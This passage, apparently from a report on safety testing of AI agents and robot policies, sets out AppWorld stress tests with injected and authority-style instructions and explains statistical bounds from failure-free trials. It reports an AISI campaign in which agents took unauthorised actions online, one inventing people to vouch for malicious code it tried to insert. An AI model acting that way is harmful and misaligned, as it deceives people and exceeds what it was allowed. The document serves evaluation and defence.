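The study used AppWorld, a simulated set of nine apps in which an agent can send messages, make payments and change settings. Each of the 618 tasks has a clean version, called the *twin*, up to four versions with one added problem each, and a version with all the problems that fit the task. The instruction and the correct result are the same in every version, so any difference in the average success rate comes from the added material and from chance. There were 202,290 runs across 3,678 versions and 16 models.

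In one task, the user asks the agent to change a password to one that the user has chosen. The added problems are of these kinds:

- *Authority:* somebody other than the user asks for a change to the task. A friend might write that the chosen password is too short and suggest another.
- *Injection:* text in a record tells whoever reads it to do something unrelated to the task.
- *Boundary:* text that the agent reads calls for a change in an app that the task doesn't require.
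- *Fault:* an action returns an error that doesn't reveal whether the action took effect, so repeating it blindly may, for example, pay somebody twice.

The first three are in the records when the run begins. The fault occurs in the interface between the agent and the apps during the run. The averages over the 16 models were:

| Added problem | Share of the twin's successes lost | Runs in which the agent came across the text | Runs in which it complied, once it had |
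|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 42.2% | 77.4% | 46.2% |
| Boundary | 19.3% | 64.7% | 23.9% |
| Injection | 9.7% | 56.0% | 19.5% |
| Fault | 21.8% | – | – |

The last two columns come from runs with all the problems present. Adding all the problems reduced the average success rate from 69.5% to 31.3%. Irreversible effects outside the task, which come closest to harm in this report's sense, rose from 1.5% to 20.0% of runs.

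High scores in the clean world did not prevent large drops when text was added. The five models with the best clean scores fell from 92.9% to 46.3% on average, almost twice the drop of the five weakest. One reason is that stronger agents come across more of the added text. The ranking also changed. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 92.4% to 27.5%, while GPT-6 Astra fell only from 90.8% to 72.5%.

Repeated runs suggest that many of these failures depend on the initial state rather than chance. Thirteen models attempted every version four times. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 92.5% of single attempts in the clean world, but with all the problems present it solved only 44.0% of the tasks in any of its four attempts. If it had simply failed half the time on each task, it would have solved about 94% of them at least once. For all 13 models, tasks they no longer solved in any attempt accounted for more of the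 loss than tasks they solved only sometimes.

As with the robot arms, testing one change at a time can miss failures. Lia and Dipta report that at most 18.9% of the types of failure that appeared with all the problems present did not appear in any of the matching runs with a single problem.

The sizes of these effects depend on how Lia and Dipta built the problems. Agents lost 3.6% of their successes when an injected text arrived in an email and 24.3% when it arrived in a text message. In 195 of the 206 scenarios behind the tasks, Lia and Dipta also added a sentence telling the agent to read the user's texts or emails, which makes it more likely to find the added material. The twin includes this sentence too, so the comparison stays fair, but agents without that instruction might meet the problems less often. Three models, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, ran only once per version.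 All the evidence comes from AppWorld, apart from a trial on ten tasks from another benchmark. Lia and Dipta placed every problem by hand, so the results show how agents behave when these problems are present at the start, but not how often users' inboxes contain them.

### Rare starts and starts that the tests left out

A test campaign can miss a hazard set because the starting states in it are rare, or because the test procedure never produces them. The motor in the earlier example fails from rare starting states, so enough further trials would eventually find the failure. More trials will not help if the procedure never produces the states that lead to failure.

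The initial states from which the Patriot failed were common in use. A battery that runs for 100 hours spends the last 80 in the hazard set, so a single test at a randomly chosen hour would have had an 80% chance of exposing the fault. Failures of the 2025 robot policies were also easy to expose. When the arm started in a changed pose, even the best of the ten policies in LIBERO-Plus failed about half the time, so five trials from such poses would have had a 97% chance of producing at least one failure. Messages from a friend that contradict the user's request are probably common too, though nobody has measured how common.

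The 787 is the clearest exception. Suppose an aircraft stays powered for the full 248 days and a ten-hour flight begins at a random moment in that period. The chance that the counters overflow during the flight is about 1 in 600, and it's zero for any aircraft whose operator switches it off more often. Tests that begin with a restart would also exclude this initial state, so the case belongs to both kinds.

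Most of the recorded cases therefore seem to involve common starts that the tests left out. Such cases are probably overrepresented, however, because researchers who build a benchmark choose changes they expect to matter and need failures that show up within a few trials. A mode that appears from one start in a million rarely shows up in tests or accident reports, and finding it may require analysing the policy itself, as with the neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance.

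## What does a run of failure-free trials establish, and how many trials can testers afford?

A run of failure-free trials puts an upper limit on how often a policy fails under the test conditions. The limit depends only on the number of trials and the risk of error that the testers accept. Doubling the number of trials roughly halves the limit.

### The chance of missing the mode

Suppose testers draw every initial state independently from the test distribution, and every start in the hazard set leads to visible harm before the trial ends. One trial misses the hazard set with probability 1 − ε, so n trials all miss it with probability

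(1 − ε)^n

For the motor in the earlier example, ε is about 6.3 in 100,000. Ten thousand trials all miss its hazard set with probability 0.53, and testers need about 47,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. For the weaker motor, whose basin ends at 0.5, they need only 65 trials for the same chance.

In practice testers don't know ε, so they run the calculation backwards and ask which values of ε would make a clean campaign unlikely. If "unlikely" means a probability of 5%, they set (1 − ε)^n equal to 0.05 and solve for ε. This gives the 95% upper confidence bound:

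1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For most purposes, 3/n is a good enough approximation of the bound, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − ε is close to −ε when ε is small. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It always gives a slightly higher number than the exact formula, so it never understates the bound. For 90% confidence the 3 becomes 2.3, and for 99% it becomes 4.6.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound | 3/n | Harmful episodes per million at the bound | Chance of missing a mode with ε = 1 in 1,000 |
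|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 259,000 | 99% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% | 58,000 | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% | 10,000 | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% | 3,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% | 300 | 0.005% |

Three hundred clean trials are therefore compatible with about 10,000 harmful episodes in a million uses, even if users start the system in the same states, and in the same proportions, as the testers did. This is an upper limit, and the true number may well be zero.

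The bound never reaches zero, however large n is. After a million clean trials it is 3 in a million, and a mode that occurs from one start in a hundred million would go undetected in that many trials 99% of the time. If people will use a system M times and the testers want to show that the expected number of harms in those uses is below one, the bound has to be below 1/M. That takes about 3M clean trials, three times as many as the number of uses.

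When chance plays a part in a trial, the same bound applies to the overall failure rate instead of the hazard probability.

### What "95% confidence" means

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that a 95% bound of 1% means that if the failure rate were above 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. The 95% therefore describes how reliably the campaign would detect a policy with a failure rate above the bound, and is not the probability that the particular policy that passed has a failure rate below 1%.

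The difference matters if bad policies are common. Suppose a test house receives 1,000 policies that all fail in 1.1% of trials, and it runs each one 300 times. About 36 will pass without a failure. The test house can correctly report a 95% upper bound of 1.0% on the failure rate of each, but all 36 bounds will be too low. The procedure is still valid, because it gives a wrong bound for fewer than 5% of the 1,000 policies, but that low error rate doesn't protect someone who buys one of the 36.

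### One failure, more trials and several test conditions

GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, build an acceptance test on these bounds. They have in mind a buyer who receives a policy as a sealed program and can only run black-box tests on it. In their main example the buyer accepts the policy if the upper bound on its failure probability, at 90% confidence, is no more than 5%. That takes 45 trials without a failure. (At 95% confidence it would take 59.)

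The buyer needs 77 trials in total if one fails, 105 if two fail and 306 if ten fail. Testers can therefore make up for a failure with more trials when the claim is about the failure *probability*, but a single confirmed harm from a start in the stated range refutes a claim of absence, however many trials they run.

GS and colleagues suggest that testers can start with a small number of trials and add more for as long as the policy still has a chance of passing. This saves work, but the numbers above hold only if the testers chose the number of trials beforehand. Suppose a buyer runs 45 trials, accepts the policy if none fail, and continues to 77 if exactly one does, accepting it if there are no more failures. A policy that fails just over 5% of the time passes the first check with probability 9.9% and the second, after one early failure, with probability 4.6%. The buyer therefore has about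 a 14.5% chance of accepting a policy that should be rejected, although the stated risk was 10%, and further extensions would raise that chance again. Testers who want to stop early need a procedure designed for it.

Testing several conditions also takes more trials than testing one. If a buyer tests nine levels of sensor and motor noise, each with a 10% risk of a wrong bound, the chance that at least one bound is wrong can be far above 10%. GS and colleagues handle this with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted risk by the number of conditions. Each condition then needs 88 failure-free trials instead of 45, or 792 altogether.

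Their own experiments used 10,000 simulated episodes for each policy and condition. One policy, which controls a four-legged robot with a speed limit, had no safety violations in 10,000 undisturbed episodes, so the upper bound on its violation rate was 0.04%. When the experimenters added small, deliberately unfavourable errors to what the policy observed, it had 48 violations in 10,000 episodes. The bound was presumably correct for the undisturbed simulator, but the observed rate in the disturbed one was 0.48%, about twelve times the bound.

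The zero also depended on the definition of harm. The simulator adds up a safety cost during each episode, and GS and colleagues counted a violation only if the total exceeded 100. This policy's total averaged about 30 per episode. When they lowered the limit to 25, the upper bound on the rate of failures of any kind, averaged over nine levels of disturbance, rose from 3% to 80%.

### Does testing make absence more probable?

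When a policy runs 30,000 times without harm, it becomes more likely that the policy has no harmful mode at all. The confidence bound leaves this out, but we can calculate the increase in probability with a Bayesian analysis.

The assessor starts with a *prior*, a probability for each possibility before the test. Let π be the prior probability that the hazard set is empty, and suppose that if it isn't empty, its probability is exactly ε. An empty hazard set produces a clean campaign every time, while the alternative produces one with probability (1 − ε)^n. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of absence after n clean trials is

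π / (π + (1 − π)(1 − ε)^n)

Take even odds between no hazard and a hazard of 1 in 10,000. After 1,000 clean trials the probability of absence has moved from 0.5 to only 0.525, because a policy with the hazard would also have passed about nine times out of ten. After 30,000 trials it is about 0.95. Both the starting odds and the assumed size of the hazard affect the result:

| Prior probability of absence | Hazard probability if there is one | After 1,000 clean trials | After 30,000 clean trials |
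|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 100 | 0.99996 | almost 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.525 | 0.953 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.5002 | 0.507 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.109 | 0.691 |
| 0.9 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.909 | 0.994 |

In the one-in-a-million row, thirty thousand clean trials leave the assessor almost exactly where she started, and reaching 0.95 would take about three million. The Bayesian reply therefore works well against hazards that the campaign had a fair chance of triggering and very poorly against smaller ones. The assessor also has to decide how small the hazard might be before she has seen any evidence about it.

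A prior can also rule out absence from the beginning. In *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems*, Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer (2017) describe the rate of hazardous events with a gamma distribution, a smooth curve over all rates above zero. This is convenient because n clean tests add n to one of its two parameters and leave the other unchanged. But a smooth curve gives every exact rate, including zero, a probability of zero. Clean tests push the curve towards zero, but the probability of absence stays at zero. An assessor who wants evidence to count in favour of absence has to give absence some probability at the outset.

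A gamma prior can also take the place of many tests. In its simplest form (with the other parameter set to 1), a prior whose adjustable parameter is 20,000 gives the same answer as starting that parameter at zero and observing 20,000 failure-free tests. If a regulator requires the equivalent of 30,000 such tests, the manufacturer has to run only 10,000, and the other two thirds of the evidence is assumed.

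Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini drew out a discouraging consequence in a 1993 paper on very high dependability in software. Suppose an assessor begins with no preference among failure rates. After t hours without a failure, the chance that the system survives another t hours is

t / (t + t) = 1/2

A system that has run for a year without failing then has only an even chance of getting through the next year. That will seem odd to anyone with good reasons to trust the design, but they have to include those reasons in the prior, because a year without failures doesn't provide them.

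### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few assessors can justify a complete prior distribution. Zhao and colleagues point out that people usually choose one because it looks plausible or makes the mathematics easy, which adds assumptions nobody has argued for. The choice hardly matters when the data include many failures, but the conclusion can depend heavily on it when there are none.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* (CBI) was developed for systems such as nuclear protection software by Strigini and others, many of them at the Centre for Software Reliability in London. It requires much less from the assessor, who states only what she can defend, for example "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand". Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement. The assessor uses CBI to find the one that gives the most pessimistic conclusion, and reports that conclusion.

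In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor has prior confidence θ that the failure probability is no higher than an engineering goal, g. She wants to show that it is below a less demanding bound, b. They prove that the most pessimistic prior has only two points. When there have been no failures, one point sits at g, with probability θ, since that is the worst rate which still meets the goal. The other sits just above b, with probability 1 − θ, because an unacceptable policy is hardest to expose when it is only slightly unacceptable. The guaranteed confidence after n clean trials is then

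θ(1 − g)^n / (θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n)

With a goal of 1 in 100,000, a bound of 1 in 10,000 and a required confidence of 95%, an assessor whose θ is 0.5 needs about 32,700 failure-free trials, slightly more than the 30,000 of the ordinary confidence bound. She needs about 57,100 if θ is 0.1, about 8,300 if it is 0.9, and none if it is 0.95, because she is already confident enough. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly concludes that CBI could reduce the test miles required for self-driving cars to a feasible level if confidence is already fairly high.

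The argument then depends on where θ comes from. Zhao and colleagues propose using the track record of similar systems that passed similar verification, specifically the fraction that turned out to be free of safety faults after long use. Engineers may have such a record for a simple emergency-stop unit, but they mostly don't for a learned policy. Zhao and colleagues say that engineers still cannot prove such a design correct, and suggest basing prior confidence on the simpler safety unit that monitors it.

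Under CBI, clean trials alone can't raise the guaranteed probability that a hazard is absent. Suppose an assessor gives absence a probability of 0.5 and is unwilling to say how small a hazard might be if it exists. The most pessimistic prior puts the other half on a hazard so rare that the planned campaign has practically no chance of finding it. The guaranteed probability of absence is then 0.5 before the test and remains 0.5 after a billion clean trials. To raise it, she has to argue, on grounds other than clean trials, that any hazard must be at least some stated size.

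The same assessor can, however, say something useful about the near future. With a probability of 0.5 on absence and the worst possible assumption about the rest, 10,000 clean trials guarantee:

- a 99.7% chance that the next 100 trials are clean
- a 97.4% chance that the next 1,000 are clean
- an 82.8% chance that the next 10,000 are clean

The last figure differs from the 50% in Littlewood and Strigini's calculation only because absence is given its own probability. This makes a difference because a hazard large enough to threaten the next 10,000 trials would probably have shown up in the last 10,000, while a much smaller one will probably stay hidden for a while longer.

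Bishop and colleagues turned this kind of guarantee into a plan for releasing self-driving cars, which they call *confidence bootstrapping*. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes how a small early release limits the risk, and how safe operation at each stage then supports a more confident prediction for the next. This is a sensible way to manage a risk that testers can't eliminate, but the later evidence comes from use, so members of the public may be the ones who discover any harmful mode.

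Calling a prior "conservative" can mislead, because the worst prior for one question isn't the worst for another. In the examples above, the pessimistic hazard was just over 1 in 10,000 for the question about the bound, vanishingly small for the question about absence, and around 1 in 11,000 for the question about the next 10,000 trials. Zhao and colleagues warn that assessors who confuse such questions can get an optimistic answer while believing it is cautious. Salako and Muhammad find a related problem in records with too little detail. If a log shows that a car's safety monitor made a mistake but not whether it braked needlessly or failed to brake, even a cautious use of the log may give dangerously optimistic results.

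Their paper also notes that, even in a failure-free campaign, a safe outcome after a monitor intervenes doesn't show whether the intervention was necessary. Testers have to reconstruct what the policy would have done next, usually in a simulator, and that reconstruction can be wrong. Without this analysis, a trial that a safety driver cut short shouldn't count as a failure-free trial of the policy.

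### Ten billion hours for an aircraft

Aviation is where the arithmetic first looked hopeless. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli, two researchers at NASA, consider a system that may fail with probability 10^−9 during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for about 10^10 hours on average before it fails. They calculate how long testers would have to wait, on average, for the first failure:

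| Copies of the system on test | Expected time to first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli add that such systems usually cost too much to test more than ten copies. The times above are for seeing one failure. By the rule of three, a 95% upper bound of 10^−9 on the probability of failure per mission requires three billion missions without a failure, or 3 × 10^10 hours. With 10,000 copies running day and night, that would take about 340 years.

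They also examine a shortcut in which engineers repair each fault as they find it and extrapolate the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear. Across six programs, the estimated wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Zhao and colleagues make a similar objection to safety claims for self-driving cars that are based on a decline in how many times human drivers take over.

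There is one exception. The expected test time is

R·K·t / P

where P is the permitted failure probability for a mission of length t, K is how many inputs the system handles per hour, and R is how long it takes to test one input. A flight-control computer handles at least ten inputs a second. If a test takes a tenth of a second per input, the wait is over a million years. A system that handles one input an hour needs 31.7 years at the same testing speed. At one input a day it needs 1.32 years, and at one a month only 16 days. Testers can therefore demonstrate extreme reliability for a system that acts rarely, provided they can test each action very quickly.

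Butler and Finelli don't think this helps much with real-time control. Slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and someone or something must also check every answer. For closed loops, the nearest equivalent is a fast simulator. If a computer can simulate eight seconds of the motor's operation in a millisecond, 47,000 trials take less than a minute. The result applies to the real motor only as far as the simulator reproduces its behaviour.

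Butler and Finelli's calculation also assumes that the probability of failure per input stays constant over time. If it varies, they explain in a footnote, testers would have to put the system into a random state typical of a given moment in its mission, feed it random inputs, and repeat this for every moment of interest. The Patriot battery, with its growing clock error, would have needed this kind of testing. Butler and Finelli conclude that if testing is infeasible when the probability is constant, it is also infeasible when the probability varies.

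Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same general conclusion with a Bayesian analysis. As Zhao and colleagues summarise it, some systems need such high reliability that justifying confidence in it from failure-free operation alone would take an infeasible amount of testing. Testers can run more trials if each one takes less time or money, but the bound still falls only in inverse proportion to the number of trials.

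### Hundreds of millions of miles for a car

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, applied the same classical statistics to self-driving cars, and their study became the standard reference on how many test miles a safety claim needs. Morton and colleagues estimate that human drivers in the United States average 530,000 miles between police-reported crashes and 100 million miles between fatal crashes. Applying the same statistics to these estimates, a manufacturer would need about 1.6 million miles without a police-reported crash, or 300 million without a fatal one, to show at 95% confidence that its car does at least as well.

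A test programme can reach the first number. Zhao and colleagues report that Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads by 2020. If a fleet drove that distance without a fatal crash, the 95% upper bound on its fatal crash rate would be one per 6.7 million miles, 15 times the human rate. Zhao and colleagues also mention goals of two or three orders of magnitude better than human drivers. Showing with the same confidence that a fleet has at most one fatal event per ten billion miles would take 30 billion miles without one.

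A commercial fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would cover 300 million miles in 1,000 days. By then the system would have been in general use for almost three years, so the evidence would come too late to inform the decision to release it. The fleet would also have to run the same software throughout, but manufacturers usually update it as they test. Assessors can still count some of the miles driven before an update if they have good reason to believe the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues extend CBI in this direction, with a joint prior for the failure rates before and after a change.

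Even with fixed software, miles are a crude measure of testing for a mode that depends on the initial state. In the calculation, every mile has the same, independent chance of failure, so a million miles on a dry motorway count as much as a million in city traffic, though they include far fewer kinds of starting situation. Morton and colleagues acknowledge this problem and assume that testing covers the whole range of intended conditions evenly.

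Simulated miles are far cheaper, and Waymo had run over ten billion of them by 2020, about 500 for every real one.

### Tens of trials for robots and agents

Campaigns for robots and software agents are much smaller than any of these. The table includes three of the robot-arm benchmarks described earlier, and gives the 95% bound for a campaign of each size if every trial were clean. (Most of these campaigns did record failures, so only their sizes matter here.)

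| Campaign | Trials | 95% bound if clean | Chance of missing a 1% mode | Chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndustrialVLA-Bench, per configuration | 3 | 63% | 97% | 99.97% |
| WorldFailBench, per step | 10 | 25.9% | 90% | 99.9% |
| CORE-RL, minimum for acceptance | 45 | 6.4% | 64% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO-PRO, per task | 50 | 5.8% | 61% | 99.5% |
| AISI, all runs | 122 | 2.4% | 29% | 98.8% |
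| CORE-RL, per condition | 10,000 | 0.03% | practically zero | 37% |

Physical robots are slow to test because somebody has to put the objects back after every trial. At one minute per trial, including the reset, 300 trials take five hours and 30,000 take 500 hours. Three million trials, enough for a bound of one in a million, would occupy a single robot for nearly six years without a break. The benchmarks in the table ran in simulation, where more trials require little more than computing time, so their small trial counts reflect their purpose, which is to compare policies. Fifty trials are enough to distinguish a policy that succeeds 90% of the time from one that succeeds 40% of the time, but far too few to support a claim about rare harm.

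The AISI row comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which in July 2026 ran seven models as autonomous agents tasked with breaking into two simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* gives a total of 122 runs. If a harmful mode occurred in 1% of runs, the probability of it appearing in none of 122 runs would be 0.29.

In 10 of the 122 runs in this campaign, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use.

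How the runs were divided among the models matters more than the total. Claude Mythos 5 had 43 runs, nine of which contained unauthorised actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol had 35, one of which did. The other five models shared the remaining 44 runs, an average of just under nine each, and had none. Nine clean runs are too few to show that any one of these five behaves better. A model with GPT-5.6 Sol's observed rate of one in 35 would get through nine runs without incident 77% of the time, and one with Mythos 5's rate would do so 12% of the time. For a single model, nine clean runs give an upper bound of 28% on the rate of runs with unauthorised actions.

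A repeat of the whole campaign could easily have looked different. If the attempt to insert malicious code is something that happens in one run out of 122, then another 122 runs would miss it with probability 0.37. (This assumes independent runs, and here they weren't quite independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.)

Testers can also mistake a harmful trial for a failure-free one. In this episode, AISI noticed the behaviour because its general security monitoring picked up traffic leaving through an anonymity network. It had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they ran. Staff went through all the runs only afterwards, with automated scans and by hand, and AISI is now checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed. The formulas assume that no harm occurred in the trials counted as failure-free,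 but testers know only that they saw none. If they detect half of all harmful trials, a campaign with no observed harm gives a bound of 6/n instead of 3/n, so 300 trials give the same bound as 150 would with perfect detection.

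## How does the choice of starting states change what the trials show?

An upper confidence bound applies only to the distribution from which the testers drew their starting states. In *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing*, Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022) present a theorem on clean runs that requires testers to draw starting states independently from one distribution over the set of states they want to make a claim about. If the starting states in use come from another distribution, or if the draws aren't independent, the same number of clean trials may support a much weaker claim.

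### Starts that are more spread out in use

In the motor example, testers draw starts with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the device fails from about 6.3 starts in 100,000. If starts in use have a standard deviation of 0.5, the edge of the hazard set is two standard deviations from the centre instead of four, although the motor, the policy and the hazard set are unchanged. About 4.6% of starts then lie beyond that edge, so the device fails about 720 times as often in use as in testing.

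Testers who run 10,000 trials here have a slightly better than even chance of finding no failures. They would then report a 95% upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate. Their calculation would be correct, but the failure rate in use would be about 150 times that bound.

Testers can carry a bound over to use if they know how far the two distributions differ. Let T(s) be the probability of start s in testing and D(s) its probability in use. Suppose that no start is more than W times as likely in use as in testing, so that D(s) ≤ W·T(s) for every s. With p(s) as the chance of failure from s,

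failure rate in use = Σ D(s)·p(s) ≤ W · Σ T(s)·p(s) = W × failure rate in testing

After n clean trials, the 95% bound for use is therefore about 3W/n. If W is 10, the testers need ten times as many trials to make the same claim. The inequality holds wherever the hazard set lies, so they don't need to know its location.

For a continuous quantity, W is the largest ratio between the two probability densities. In the motor example that ratio is

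0.5·e^(6x²)

The ratio is 0.5 at the centre, about 200 at the edge of the hazard set, 365,000 at a distance of 1.5 and 13 billion at a distance of 2. It grows without limit as distance increases, so no finite W exists and the rule gives no bound, however many clean trials there are.

Testers who know the whole deployment distribution can still bound the failure rate in use. Ten thousand clean trials limit the hazard set to 0.03% of the test draws. The worst hazard set of that size consists of the starts with the highest ratio, which are the outermost ones, beyond about 0.904. In use, 7.1% of starts lie that far out, so the testers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate in use is at most 7.1%. The true rate is 4.6%. For a device that never failed, they would need about 12 million trials with the narrow starts to lower this limit to 1%, compared with 300 trials with starts drawn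 as in use.

### Carrying a bound over by classes of starts

Engineers who test nuclear protection systems have long dealt with this problem. They call the deployment distribution the *operational profile*. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) says that one of the main problems of reliability testing is that a result is specific to one profile.

Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, divide the situations that a system has to handle into classes. If class i makes up a share pᵢ of use and has passed nᵢ tests, the 95% bound on the failure rate in use is about

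3 × the largest value of pᵢ/nᵢ

This is the transfer rule again, with W as the largest ratio between a class's share of use and its share of the tests.

In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, a system passes 3,000 tests in five classes, and the rarest class has only six of them, or 0.2%. If use has the same mix, the bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. If the rarest class instead makes up 10.2% of use, its share of use is 51 times its share of the tests (W = 51), and the bound rises to 5.1%. An exact calculation gives 4.0%, because six clean tests can't rule out a failure rate of 39% within that class, and 39% of 10.2% is 4.0%. Bishop and Povyakalo describe the change as a loss of relevant tests, since only about 59 of the 3,000 count towards a claim about the new mix.

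The remedy takes fairly few extra tests. With 300 more in the rarest class, the worst case falls to 2.2 in 1,000. With 300 more in each of the five classes, the original bound holds for any shift of up to ten percentage points. Testers who know only that no class makes up more than half of use need about 1,500 tests in every class, or 7,500 altogether.

The rule assumes that the failure probability within each class is the same in use as in testing. Suppose the motor's testers use two classes, starts to the left of zero and starts to the right. Each class makes up half of the tests and half of use, so W is 1 and the formula leaves the bound unchanged. But the failure rate rises 720-fold, because within both classes the starts in use tend to be farther from zero than those in testing. The classes have to be narrow enough that the mix of starts inside each one is the same in use as in testing,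 and testers can't check this for a variable they didn't record.

Bishop rescales the bound according to how often each segment of the program's code runs. This would fail for the motor in the same way, because its one-line rule runs equally often from every starting state.

All of this requires an estimate of the deployment distribution. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes to model how likely each situation is in use and to draw test cases at random from the model. If tests from another distribution already exist, testers reweight the results by class. Reweighting is useful when some tests failed, but if none did, every result is zero and so is any weighted average of them. The paper's confidence interval has a half-width proportional to √(p̂/n), where p̂ is the observed failure rate, so with no failures its width is zero too. Testers then need a bound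 like Bishop and Povyakalo's instead.

The mix of starting states can also change after release. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) describes how to monitor this mix in use, recalculate the risk when it shifts and run more tests to bring the risk back down. In its model, a class that has passed t tests has a failure probability of 1/(t + 2), so an untested class has a failure probability of 1/2. This is suitably cautious, but it applies only to classes that somebody has defined.

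### Repeated trials from the same start

When the policy and its environment are both deterministic, fifty trials made up of ten repeats from each of five starts amount to only five tests. If they are all clean, the 95% bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 45%

and not the 5.8% that 50 independent starts would give. Weng and colleagues leave duplicate runs out of their analysis for this reason.

When chance plays a part, a repeat provides some new information. How much depends on ρ, the correlation between the results of two trials from the same start. If every start has the same failure probability, ρ is 0 and a repeat is as good as a new start. If each start either always fails or never does, ρ is 1 and repeats are worthless. With k trials from each start, each result is correlated with k − 1 others, and this multiplies the variance of the average failure rate by

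1 + (k − 1)ρ

Statisticians call this factor the *design effect*. Dividing the number of trials by it gives the number of independent trials that would be equally informative.

The nut-and-peg task, in which a quarter of the starts produced nearly all the failures, shows how large the factor can be. Ankile and colleagues' results imply a ρ of at least 0.42. If their 80 starts had been drawn at random, the design effect with 50 trials per start would be about 22, and the 4,000 trials would estimate the average no more precisely than about 180 independent trials.

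Testers can't estimate ρ from a campaign with no failures, because all the results are the same. They can instead use the number of different starts, m, as the sample size. A start that fails with probability p passes k trials with probability (1 − p)^k, which is never more than 1 − p. So the bound for m independent tests is valid for m random starts with any number of repeats, whatever ρ is, and the 45% figure holds for a random policy as well as a deterministic one.

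Trials can also be correlated without being exact repeats. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a set of simulated factory tasks, a robot does one job after another without a reset, so each job begins in the state that the earlier jobs left. The paper advises testers to treat a whole run as one observation or to account for the dependence between its jobs. Trials that start close together can be correlated too. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) pairs each real trial with 20 simulated ones, which start at random points in a 2 cm square around the real start, and averages the 20 into a single result. Counting them as one result seems right, since most of the 20 probably end alike.

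Whether trials are independent depends on what the testers reset. The safety standard IEC 61508 assumes that test runs are independent with respect to the cause of a failure. Bishop and Povyakalo consider this reasonable for a reactor protection system, because operators normally reset it after each shutdown and the software then starts from the same initial state. But in use the system may run for months before it has to act, whereas testers can simulate an emergency immediately after a reset. Thousands of such tests would all run with the clock near zero. A hundred tests of the Patriot battery on one afternoon would have shown little more about the effect of its clock than a single test.

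A small doubt about whether trials are independent can limit how confident an assessor becomes, however many clean trials she sees. Suppose she thinks a system is equally likely to never fail or to fail once in 1,000 trials. She also thinks there is a 10% chance that her trials were all effectively the same trial. If they were, a faulty system would almost certainly pass them all. Her confidence that the system never fails therefore can't rise above about 91%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) applies conservative Bayesian inference to this problem. Its theorem lets assessors check how well their confidence holds up when they doubt independence. The paper illustrates the theorem with a target of 1 failure in 10,000 demands, which was used for the protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station. *Demonstrating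 Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) takes a similar approach.

### How to divide a budget between new starts and repeats

Setting up a new start often takes longer than running a trial from it. Suppose it takes as long as c trials. One start with k trials then costs c + k, and the cost of each effective independent trial is

(c + k) · (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

Multiplied out, this is the sum of two parts that don't depend on k and two that do. One of these, kρ, grows with k, and the other, c(1 − ρ)/k, shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

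k = √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ)

If a new start takes nine minutes to set up and a trial takes one minute, c is 9. With a ρ of 0.4, the best k is 3.7, or about four trials per start. With a ρ of 0.01, the best k is about 30. For a policy that always does the same thing from the same start, the formula gives zero, so testers should run only one trial from each start.

Here are three ways to spend 500 minutes when ρ is 0.4:

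| Trials per start | Starts | Trials | Effective independent trials | 95% bound if clean, for any ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 5.8% |
| 4 | 38 | 152 | 69 | 7.6% |
| 30 | 12 | 360 | 29 | 22% |

The best number of trials per start depends on what the testers want to know. Four trials per start give the most precise estimate of the average failure rate, but one trial per start gives the lowest guaranteed bound, because that bound depends only on the number of starts. Testers looking for a harmful mode usually have no estimate of ρ, so they should spend their time on new starts unless they have reason to think that hazardous starts fail only occasionally.

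### Lists, random draws, strata and grids

*Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) notes that tests of robot arms are often limited to between 10 and 60 trials. With so few trials, testers have good reasons not to pick the starting states at random, but each way of picking them supports a different claim.

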